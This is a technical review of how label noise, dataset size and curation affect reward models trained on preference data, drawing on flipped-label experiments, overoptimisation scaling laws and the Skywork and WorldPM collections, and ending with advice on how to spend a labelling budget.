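Adding errors to preference labels is easier than finding the ones already there. Experimenters therefore reverse or resample some of the labels in an existing dataset, then compare a reward model trained on the altered labels with one trained on the originals. Because the added errors are random, these experiments can test the theory's prediction that random noise has an effect like that of losing data.

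### Redundant comparisons and flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin first measured how much of a dataset a reward model needs, which they call the effective sample size. They trained four language models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, on growing subsets of HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons. The models needed 10–25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of the held-out accuracy they reached with all of it, but at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF.

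Adding data did less for scores on RewardBench, whose prompts come from other sources. Larger subsets often brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the score. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. For example, 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, apparently on the benchmark's safety questions. This test used the original labels, so it doesn't separate the effects of noise, bias and irrelevant prompts.

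They then flipped each training label with a fixed probability. For each model, the table shows the share of its best held-out accuracy that it kept at a flip rate of 30%.

| Language model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
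| Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that label noise doesn't affect a reward model's performance until 30–40% of labels are wrong. On RewardBench, accuracy stayed fairly stable when up to 30% of labels were flipped, and accuracy on the ordinary chat and safety questions stayed fairly stable up to 40%. Most of the models did too poorly on the hard chat and reasoning questions for any effect of the noise to be visible.

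"Unaffected" is too strong for the figures in the table, because random guessing would also keep much of the best accuracy. If the best accuracy is 70%, guessing keeps 71% of it. Llama 2, which kept 78.9% on HH-RLHF, would then be right on only 55% of pairs.

These losses are larger than the effective-sample-size test predicts. For near-ties, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is as informative as 16% of the same comparisons with their original labels. This holds even if the original labels contain random errors, because each source of flips multiplies the majority's margin by its own factor. Since 10–25% of HH-RLHF gives 95% of full accuracy, the flips should reduce accuracy by about 5%, but the measured losses were 7% to 21%. Clear preferences lose more information to flips than near-ties do, which may explain part of the difference. The 21% loss may also be a chance result, since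 the other three models lost 7% to 11% and the table has no error bars.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when a reward model's rankings change. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, based on DeBERTa and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. At 10% swaps, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the model apparently reversed its ranking of 11% of the pairs. Nearly as many pairs must have moved from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

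The average score difference between chosen and rejected responses shrank steadily as the swap rate rose. It fell to half its original size at 16% swaps for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. At 50% swaps, where the labels contain no information, accuracy was at chance, but the models still ranked responses by length. A reward model that has learned nothing useful about which response is better may therefore still have a consistent bias, which matters on new prompts of kinds the training data barely cover.

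### Why calibration can improve

Label noise can make a reward model's predicted probabilities more accurate on unfamiliar prompts. When Shen and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, the calibration error fell from 0.183 without added noise to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped.

This can happen because the original model is overconfident and the flips lower its confidence. Suppose a reward model is 90% confident on every pair in a new test but right on only 72% of them, so its calibration error is 18 points. If 30% of its training labels are flipped, a preference that would have appeared in the data with a probability of 90% now appears with a probability of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%. If the rankings stay the same, the model is now 66% confident and still 72% accurate, which makes it underconfident by 6 points.

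The improvement in calibration doesn't mean that the model is better at identifying the better response. Shen and colleagues point out that a predictor can reach zero calibration error by always predicting the average label, which is 50% when the order of the responses is random. A developer could also correct overconfidence without adding label noise, by dividing all the scores by a constant.

Shrinking all the scores by the same factor does not affect best-of-N sampling, which depends only on their order. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Noise that shrinks the scores could therefore keep the policy closer to its starting point, even if the reward model's rankings stay the same.

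### Noise in graded labels

HelpSteer2's annotators rated the strength of each preference on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3, with 0 for a tie. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, developed a training loss that uses all seven levels. Training fits the reward model together with thresholds that divide score differences into these levels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on HelpSteer2's roughly 8,700 training comparisons and corrupted 25% to 100% of the labels in two ways.

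Shift noise moves a label up or down one level with equal probability, without leaving the scale. Random noise replaces a label with one drawn uniformly from all seven levels. The first five columns of scores are from RewardBench and the last is from RM-Bench.

| Labels corrupted | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
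| Shift, 25% | 95.3% | 69.7% | 89.2% | 77.1% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| Shift, 50% | 93.0% | 72.8% | 89.5% | 76.4% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| Shift, 75% | 93.0% | 72.6% | 85.0% | 72.6% | 80.8% | 65.5% |
| Shift, 100% | 95.5% | 69.3% | 85.3% | 88.1% | 84.6% | 64.7% |
| Random, 25% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| Random, 50% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| Random, 75% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
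| Random, 100% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The model's resistance to shift noise is less impressive than it looks, because shifting a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but can't reverse a preference. Shifts in both directions are also equally likely and favour no feature of the responses, so they average out as other random errors do, although the paper calls this noise systematic and credits the learned thresholds with absorbing it. The experiment therefore doesn't test resistance to a shared bias.

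The percentages for random noise also overstate the damage to the labels. When a redrawn label replaces a preference, it keeps the original direction three times in seven, reverses it three times in seven and becomes a tie once in seven. Redrawing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of preferences and shrinks the majority's margin as much as flipping 25% would. The RewardBench average fell by 8.6 points when half the labels were redrawn. Shen and colleagues found little change on the benchmark at similar flip rates, perhaps because most of their datasets were much larger and had more redundancy.

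Small differences between rows mean little, because each row comes from one training run. Noise-free models trained with the same method and data scored 48.7% on RM-Bench's hard pairs in the paper's main results but 41.8% in the noise experiment. Reasoning scores are especially erratic. The model trained entirely on random labels scored 66.8%, higher than the one with half its labels intact. It can't have learned this from the labels, so some superficial feature probably predicts the correct answers in that part of RewardBench.

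Afsharrad and colleagues trained for five passes over the data, which gave the model several chances to memorise wrong labels. Its accuracy on the corrupted training labels fell as the noise increased, and they take this as evidence that the model did not overfit to those labels. This rules out complete memorisation, but the model may still have memorised some of the wrong labels.

### How noise affects the trained policy

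A loss of accuracy matters most if it leads to a worse policy. Gao, Alon and Metzler measured the effect on the policy directly, using the 11-billion-parameter gold reward model described earlier. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from a 770-million-parameter T5 language model and grouped them into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold model and added errors to the labels. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, so the experiment concerns implicit reward models.

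Researchers added label errors at rates from 5% to 50% in three ways. They flipped labels with a fixed probability, drew labels from a Bradley-Terry model, which makes errors more common in near-ties, or added normally distributed errors to the gold scores before comparing them. They repeated each experiment five to ten times, on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

Each 10-point increase in the label error rate lowered the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained policy still won more than half the time at a 45% error rate. At 50%, it won less than half the time, so training had made it worse.

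Averaging should produce this pattern. For near-ties, raising the flip rate from zero to 10% removes 36% of the information in a dataset, while raising it from 30% to 40% removes 75% of what is left. If a policy improves slowly with more data, its performance should therefore decline little at first and then quickly as the flip rate rises.

At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal harm. This is a little surprising, because errors in near-ties should do less harm than errors in clear preferences. However, many of the pairs may have been near-ties, because all the responses to a prompt came from the same small model at a moderate sampling temperature.

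Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried stronger regularisation. Raising the penalty for moving away from the starting policy generally did not reduce the harm, and a higher dropout rate, which randomly disables more of the network during training, made performance significantly worse. If the policy had lost performance mainly by memorising individual errors, at least one of these changes should probably have helped. The results therefore fit a loss of information better than memorisation, though neither method tests this precisely.

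### More comparisons with error-free labels

In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the amount of data without adding label errors. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and always labelled the response it scored higher as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons, held out 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy by reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling.

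As optimisation continued, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. This is called overoptimisation. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence K. For best-of-N sampling it is

K = log N − (N − 1)/N

so choosing the best of 1,000 responses uses a divergence of about 5.9. With d = √K, the gold reward closely followed

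gold reward = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how soon the reward turns down.

This decline occurred even though no labels were wrong, so label noise isn't necessary for overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also show that the simplest kind of random error can't produce it. If the proxy's score equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of proxy score brings a fixed fraction of a point in true reward:

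fraction = Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

A larger error makes the fraction smaller but never negative. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy's errors follow a different pattern, such as getting larger on unusual responses.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton checked whether small datasets did worse only because they allowed fewer training steps. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher one. The researchers could not find a clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

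### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose such a formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and test it with noisy labels. They argue that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the largest divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows.

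They derive this from a simple model. There is a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy starts with no information about rewards and can use only the comparisons. Its average gain is then at most

s√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Both terms follow from the fact that the best of n normal draws is on average at most s√(2 log n) above the mean. A policy with divergence budget K can gain at most s√(2K), about as much as it could by choosing the best of e^K responses. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so the policy can't gain more than it would from the best of those 2pM.

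For example, suppose p is 0.01 and the divergence budget K is large. With 600 comparisons the limit is 2.3 standard deviations, and with 300,000 it is 4.2. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons raises it only to 4.3. Extra comparisons don't raise the limit if K is smaller than log(1 + 2pM). If K is larger, a developer who uses the whole budget risks overoptimisation.

A policy can come close to the limit when every pair among about √(2M) responses is compared once. Without errors, these comparisons give the complete ranking, and the achievable gain grows as the square root of log(p√(2M)). For large datasets, this is within a factor of √2 of the limit.

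The limit also holds for labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, because errors can't add information. To reach the limit with noisy labels, the proof ranks each response by its share of wins. Each response takes part in about √(2M) comparisons, so random errors average out as M grows. However, the proof doesn't show how many comparisons this takes in practice. When the scale of the label noise equals s, the proof's bound on the loss from noise falls below a tenth of s only with more than 10⁷⁰ comparisons.

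In this model, comparing two responses provides no information about a third that isn't in the data. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to responses they weren't trained on. The formula is therefore better read as suggesting the shape of the curve than as explaining how reward models learn.

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model supplied the gold rewards. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one pass over 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

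In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label once from the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by the gold rewards, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They tested the proxy reward models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-N sampling and exponential tilting. Tilting gives high-scoring responses more weight and approximates reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, but they did not train a policy.

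They fitted a curve of the form a + b√(log M) to the gains. The table gives R², the share of the variation in gains that the curve accounts for.

| Reward model parameters | Method | R² without errors | R² with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6 billion | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Best-of-N | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 1.7 billion | Tilting | 0.989 | 0.953 |
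| 4 billion | Best-of-N | 0.972 | Not tested |
| 4 billion | Tilting | 0.970 | Not tested |

The gains followed much the same slow curve with noisy labels, though less closely. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out. A high R² shows that the curve has the right shape, but not how much the noise reduced gold reward at each dataset size.

The data clearly rule out the gain growing as fast as √M or M. For the smallest model with noisy labels and best-of-N sampling, a curve based on √M has an R² of 0.775 and a straight line in M has 0.537. For the same model, log M fits the noisy results as well as √(log M) does, with an R² of 0.954, so the data don't settle which of the two describes the gain. They are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is almost a straight-line function of log M, departing from it by no more than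 about 4% of its range.

The numbers of prompts and training steps grew along with the number of comparisons. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain probably came from the greater variety of prompts. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed only one step and the largest allowed 500. The check by Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggests that extra steps alone don't help, but their smallest datasets may have allowed more than one step.

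For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues also chose the N that gave the highest average gold reward on the test prompts themselves. A developer has no gold reward and might choose an N that is too large. The reported gains are therefore the best available at each dataset size and exclude any loss from overoptimisation.

This was also a mild kind of noise, because Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on pairs where the two responses are almost equally good. If a third of the labels had been wrong regardless of how clear the preference was, the reward models would probably have needed more data to reach the same gain.

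### Noise, quantity and prompt shift together

The evidence on random noise mostly supports the claim that adding more noisy data helps, but slowly. Reward models and policies get slightly worse at moderate error rates and much worse as the rate approaches 50%. In the one language-model experiment here that varied both noise and quantity, gains from noisy labels kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. These results can't be extended to labels that share a bias, because no experiment added errors that favour a feature such as length.

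None of these studies varies dataset size, label noise and prompt shift together. Aouad and colleagues tested on new prompts, but these came from Chatbot Arena, like the training prompts, and covered a similar mix of topics, with coding about a third of each set. Shen and colleagues tested on a benchmark from other sources, but they varied dataset size and flip rate in separate experiments. A study could vary both without new human labels by training reward models on subsets of several sizes at each flip rate and testing them on the same benchmark.

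## What happens when real preference collections are made larger?

Extra comparisons still help when experimenters flip labels at random. Real collections also contain shared biases, differences of taste and labels written by AI models, in unknown proportions. Researchers can test how adding more of this mixed data affects reward models by training them on increasingly large samples of it.

### Early scaling curves

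For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. If 16% of labels are flipped, the rate that fits these labelers' agreement, a measured gain of 1.1 points corresponds to a gain of about 1.6 points in true accuracy.

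*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used about 140,000 comparisons collected at Anthropic. Reward model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling added about the same amount. For *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers trained reward models on a growing set of weekly batches, and accuracy had not levelled off with all the data they had.

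| Study | Comparisons | Gain per doubling | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 8,000 to 64,000 | About 1.1 points | Held out from the same dataset |
| Bai and colleagues | Up to about 140,000 | Roughly constant, no figure stated | Held out from the same dataset |
| *Llama 2* | Weekly batches, about 1.4 million in all | Still rising, no figure stated | 1,000 held out from each batch |
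| *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, PKU-SafeRLHF | Subsets of one dataset | 2.4–4.7% | Held out from the same dataset |

All of these tests are in-distribution, and the fourth study found that larger subsets often did not improve RewardBench scores. Part of Meta's gain may also come from a closer match between training and test responses. Each batch contained responses from a newer policy, so if the researchers tested every model on all the batches, only the models trained on early batches had to score unfamiliar responses.

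Bai and colleagues chose to collect more data rather than filter annotators by how well their labels agreed with anyone else's. They hoped that varied data from many people would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked set, but they did not train on such a set for comparison. On about 320 test comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, as expected if the workers' random mistakes average out. However, the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, a shared bias that would not average out.

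OpenAI's reward models also had this kind of bias. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time.

### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Forum votes are a cheap substitute for paid comparisons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they drew two answers at random and labelled the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for one pass over these pairs. Earlier answers have more time to collect votes, so the labels probably contain systematic as well as random noise.

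They tracked the logistic loss on 12 test sets, none of which came from the forum, so all the tests were out-of-distribution.

| Type of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting errors or irrelevance in well-written responses | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective: picking correct answers in code, maths and science, or responses that follow instructions | No improvement | Falls slightly on two sets, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
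| Subjective: predicting the choices of people or GPT-4 | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

A reward model's loss can rise without the model making more ranking errors. Suppose it ranks 60% of pairs correctly. If it is 60% confident in each ranking, its average loss is 0.67, and if it is 90% confident, its average loss is 0.98. Extra data could therefore raise the loss on unfamiliar pairs by making the model more confident, without changing any rankings.

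Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective tests reward style. In the forum data, the preferred answer is usually the longer one. Early in training, the model ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly when voters had preferred the longer answer and 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about level while the second rose. The model's choices followed length more closely than the voters' choices did, but this difference shrank as the data grew. More data can therefore make a model rely less on a shortcut that the labels don't support.

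A reward model that relies less on length will look worse on a test whose labelers favour long responses. To adjust for this, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each test label from the differences between the two responses in model score, length and formatting. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but the loss still did not fall with more data. Overconfidence is unlikely to be the reason, because the formula also rescales the scores. On HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed guidelines, the adjustment changed almost nothing. Style can't fully explain why the loss did not fall, and Wang and colleagues leave the question open.

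The best amount of data also depended on the judge. The researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt and had AI judges score the chosen responses. With the 72-billion-parameter model, scores on the AlpacaEval benchmark peaked after 0.6 million training pairs, while scores on Arena-Hard kept improving until 10 million. As training went on, the reward model picked shorter responses, and only Arena-Hard's instructions tell the judge to value concise answers.

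Accuracy depended heavily on the source of the pairs. With 800,000 pairs from each forum, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% on RewardBench after training on StackExchange, 77.0% after Reddit and 69.0% after Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% and matched 62.9% of Chatbot Arena users' choices, compared with 62.8% for the model trained on the whole site. This supports the theoretical point that training comparisons must cover the relevant features of responses but need not cover the topics of the new prompts.

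### How Skywork curated 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of enlarging a preference dataset with and without cleaning it. The researchers, who work at Skywork AI, a company that publishes reward models, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and then cleaned them in two stages.

The first stage ran for eight rounds. Language models noted each pair's type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain. Human annotators used these notes to label some of the pairs. They could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

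In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. For each human-verified pair, they then took similar pairs from the unverified pool. They took eight if the reward model had ranked the verified pair wrongly, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, if the model had ranked it correctly with confidence p. For example, a correct ranking with 70% confidence added three new pairs. A group of language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. This stage produced about a million pairs.

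In the second stage, the team used two reward models to clean the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. The first was the best model from the first stage, and the second was trained only on human-verified pairs. Where the best model contradicted a recorded label, language models judged the pair again. A label could also pass without new annotation if it agreed with the second model and with either the best model or the language models. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

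### Growth with and without curation

Liu and colleagues used an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs, to separate the effects of quantity and quality. After each round, they trained reward models on all the data accumulated so far and averaged their benchmark scores. In the table, "reversed pairs" are discarded pairs put back with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

| Training pairs | Seed data | After round 4 | After round 8 |
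|---|---|---|---|
| Original, uncurated | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI models alone | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI models alone, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs from the second stage still did not produce a model that beat the initial seed model. With curated pairs, scores kept rising, and the largest gains came in the second stage.

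The curve for uncurated data is flat, so it doesn't show that the extra data did harm. Liu and colleagues describe the gains as minimal, and the seed model scored between 70.0 and 73.0 depending on how they had cleaned its data, so a final score near 72 is consistent with no change. The flat curve counts against the idea that noisy data always helps, but slowly. The extra pairs made the dataset at least four times as large, which would have added about two points at the rate OpenAI measured for summaries, though on a very different test.

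Another experiment gave a similar result. The team trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data scored 68.9, while the best model trained on a single dataset scored 69.4. This difference is weak evidence for the decrease the team inferred, because reward models it trained on three similar subsets in a different experiment differed by up to 0.6 points.

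These results may be consistent with those from StackExchange, although they seem to show less benefit from more data. The 8-billion-parameter model is close in size to the 7-billion-parameter StackExchange model, which improved on some tests, got worse on others and stayed level on the rest. Averaging over benchmarks could hide such gains and losses.

In the final training run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the 16-million-pair mixture, outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. This shows how little curated data a reward model needs, but the filters that selected those pairs relied on a much larger effort, in which annotators verified up to 500,000 pairs in the first stage.

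### Better labels from the same annotators

Liu and colleagues also tested which part of the human work mattered. The same annotators cleaned three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The seed model scored 71.0. Adding each set to the seed data raised the score to 71.4 when annotators had seen only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they had also seen the AI-written notes, and to 74.2 when they had followed the full protocol with search engines and other tools. The first gain, 0.4 points, is smaller than the 0.6-point difference between subsets, but the last, 3.2 points, is clearly larger.

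Cleaning by language models alone added 0.1 points in a related test. Showing those models similar human-verified examples added another 0.9.

Agreement rates suggest why tools helped. On objective questions, people working without AI tools reproduced 81% of the human-verified labels, language models alone reproduced 75%, and language models guided by retrieved human examples reproduced 93%. The comparison is biased towards the guided models, because annotators had used AI tools to produce the verified labels. Still, an annotator who can run code or look up a fact plausibly makes fewer mistakes, and in particular is less likely to make the systematic error of believing a confident false answer.

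### Why reversing labels helped

Adding the reversed pairs raised the score from 79.0 to 83.0 after round eight. If the discarded labels had been random, the reversed labels would have been random too and would not have produced such a gain, so the discarded labels must have been wrong more often than right. People who checked a sample agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the two reward models and 86% of the labels the models kept.

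The gain from reversing the rejected labels shows that the filter could identify errors, but not that the original noise was systematic. A good filter would reject mostly wrong labels even if annotators had made random mistakes. Suppose random errors reversed 25% of the labels in a collection and a filter classifies 90% of pairs correctly. It will reject 22.5% of all labels because they are wrong and another 7.5% by mistake, so three quarters of the rejected labels will be wrong.

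Whether reversing labels is worthwhile depends on how good the filter is. When older public reward models were used as the filter, people agreed with only 57–61% of the reversals. According to the theory for near-ties, labels that are right 60% of the time carry 4% as much information as perfect ones, while labels that are right 92% of the time carry about 70%. This may be why reversal brought no clear gain without human guidance.

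The human checks also allow a rough estimate of how many of the original labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues discarded 14 million of the 40 million pairs. If 92% of the labels on those pairs and 14% of the labels on the kept pairs were wrong, about 41% of the original labels contradicted human judgement. The true figure is probably lower, because Liu and colleagues stress that not every discarded pair was incorrect, and they reversed only some of them.

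If 41% of labels were flipped at random, 12 million near-ties would be about as informative as 360,000 clean ones. That should have been enough to match the 290,000 curated pairs, which also contain errors. The uncurated data did worse, which suggests either that its labels shared some biases or that the curated pairs suited the benchmarks better.

### Other explanations for the gain from curation

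Liu and colleagues put all the originally human-labelled pairs into the first stage, so the 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage had labels from other sources, largely AI models. Language models also wrote prompts or responses for over 99% of the full collection. If a few AI labelers supplied most of the labels, their biases would recur across millions of pairs. The flat curve is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a developer paid people for 12 million more comparisons.

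Filtering also changed the mix of topics. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropped those they couldn't decide, while the search for similar pairs favoured the kinds of question the reward model was weak on. Isolating the effect of correct labels would require an uncurated set of the same size and topic mix, which the main comparison lacks.

Curation may also have favoured what benchmarks reward. Many benchmark questions have a verifiable answer, and Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark pairs, like the pairs they kept, tend to show a strong preference signal. They removed training examples that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt, so copied questions are an unlikely cause, but the curated data and the benchmarks could still reflect the same standard for a good response.

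Some results suggest that the improvement is broader. The 8-billion-parameter model matched 77.3% of Chatbot Arena users' choices, compared with 62.2% for the company's earlier model of that size. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks when trained against the new reward model, compared with 34.4 when trained against the best older Skywork model. But the final reward models differ from the older ones in both the amount and the quality of their data, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

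The team also noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on superficial features such as text format. If this holds, contested labels do harm beyond cancelling each other out, but the team mentions it only as an informal finding that needs more study.

### Larger collections of human labels

The table of public datasets includes two collections of human votes from Chatbot Arena, with about 55,000 and 100,000 entries. Liu and colleagues do not discuss how the two compare.

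| Training data | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes | Average of the other six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, 55,000 | 67.1% | 61.8% |
| Arena, 100,000 | 69.4% | 60.4% |

The larger collection gave better results on new votes from the same site and slightly worse results elsewhere. This would be expected if a reward model learns the tastes of one group of users from the extra votes. But each row is a single training run, and the two collections probably cover different periods and chatbots, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

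Newer work on human labels is mostly about getting more out of each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on MultiPref, using agreement among annotators to measure how strong each preference is. This raised the RewardBench score by 3 points over ordinary training, and with about 30% fewer pairs it still matched ordinary training on the full set. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives some training pairs more weight than others and reports gains on real human preferences. The scaling curve in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* extends to 300,000 comparisons, but the labels come from a gold reward model, so it is not evidence for or against the pattern in the Arena data.

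## How should a fixed labelling budget be spent?

A developer who can afford 900 labels could buy one label for each of 900 pairs or three for each of 300. They must also choose the prompts, pairs and annotators before knowing which labels will be wrong. The number of labels is only a rough guide to cost. Liu and colleagues estimate that a human-annotated pair for Skywork-Reward-V2 took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

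### New pairs or repeated labels

Suppose the flip rate is 0.25, annotators err independently, and the pairs are near-ties. Each label then carries (1 − 2ε)², or 25%, of the information in a clean one, so 900 single labels are worth 225 clean pairs. If three annotators label each of 300 pairs and the developer keeps the majority choice, that choice is wrong when at least two of them err:

ε₃ = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

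This cuts the flip rate to 15.6%, but the 300 majority labels are worth only about 142 clean pairs. Giving unanimous votes more weight than split ones raises this to about 155, still well short of 225.

Single labels lose their advantage when pairs are expensive to prepare, as when an annotator must first write the prompt or hold a long conversation. If preparing a pair costs as much as two labels, the price of 900 labels buys 300 pairs with one label each, equivalent to 75 clean pairs, or 180 pairs with three labels each, equivalent to 85. The last column of the table gives the preparation cost at which the two plans are equally good.

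| Flip rate | Value of 900 single labels | Flip rate after majority vote | Value of 300 majority labels | Break-even cost of preparing a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 576 clean pairs | 2.8% | 267 clean pairs | 4.1 labels |
| 25% | 225 clean pairs | 15.6% | 142 clean pairs | 1.2 labels |
| 40% | 36 clean pairs | 35.2% | 26 clean pairs | 0.7 labels |

Repeated labels also show where annotators disagree. With a flip rate of 0.25 on every pair, three annotators are unanimous on 44% of pairs. If they instead never err on half the pairs and guess on the other half, the average flip rate is still 0.25, but they are unanimous on 62.5%. A developer who sees the second pattern can look for the prompts that cause the guessing and rewrite the instructions for them.

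Repeated labels are especially useful in a test set because they let the developer estimate the flip rate separately on familiar and new prompts, and so tell whether lower accuracy on new prompts comes from a worse reward model or noisier labels. They are less useful for comparing two reward models, since a developer can detect a difference more reliably with 900 single labels than with 300 majority labels. The experiments in *ResponseRank* used one of the four labels on each MultiPref pair, chosen at random, for training and the majority vote for testing.

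Repeated labels can't remove a bias that annotators share. If each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing a longer but worse response, a majority of three will choose it 78% of the time. The labels become more consistent, and the reward model learns a stronger preference for length.

Changing the pairs can help more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered pairs by differences in length and emoji count to give the reward model less opportunity to learn from either. Emoji use still rose sharply in two later versions of the chat model. Filtering too strictly would leave the reward model with no evidence about how much length should count.

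### More prompts or more pairs per prompt

Several responses to one prompt provide many pairs cheaply. But pairs with the same prompt partly repeat one another, because anything unusual about the prompt affects them all. If the errors on two such pairs have a correlation of ρ, then k pairs from one prompt are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

pairs from separate prompts. With ρ = 0.1, ten pairs are worth 5.3, so 10,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts tell the developer about as much as 5,300 comparisons on 5,300 prompts.

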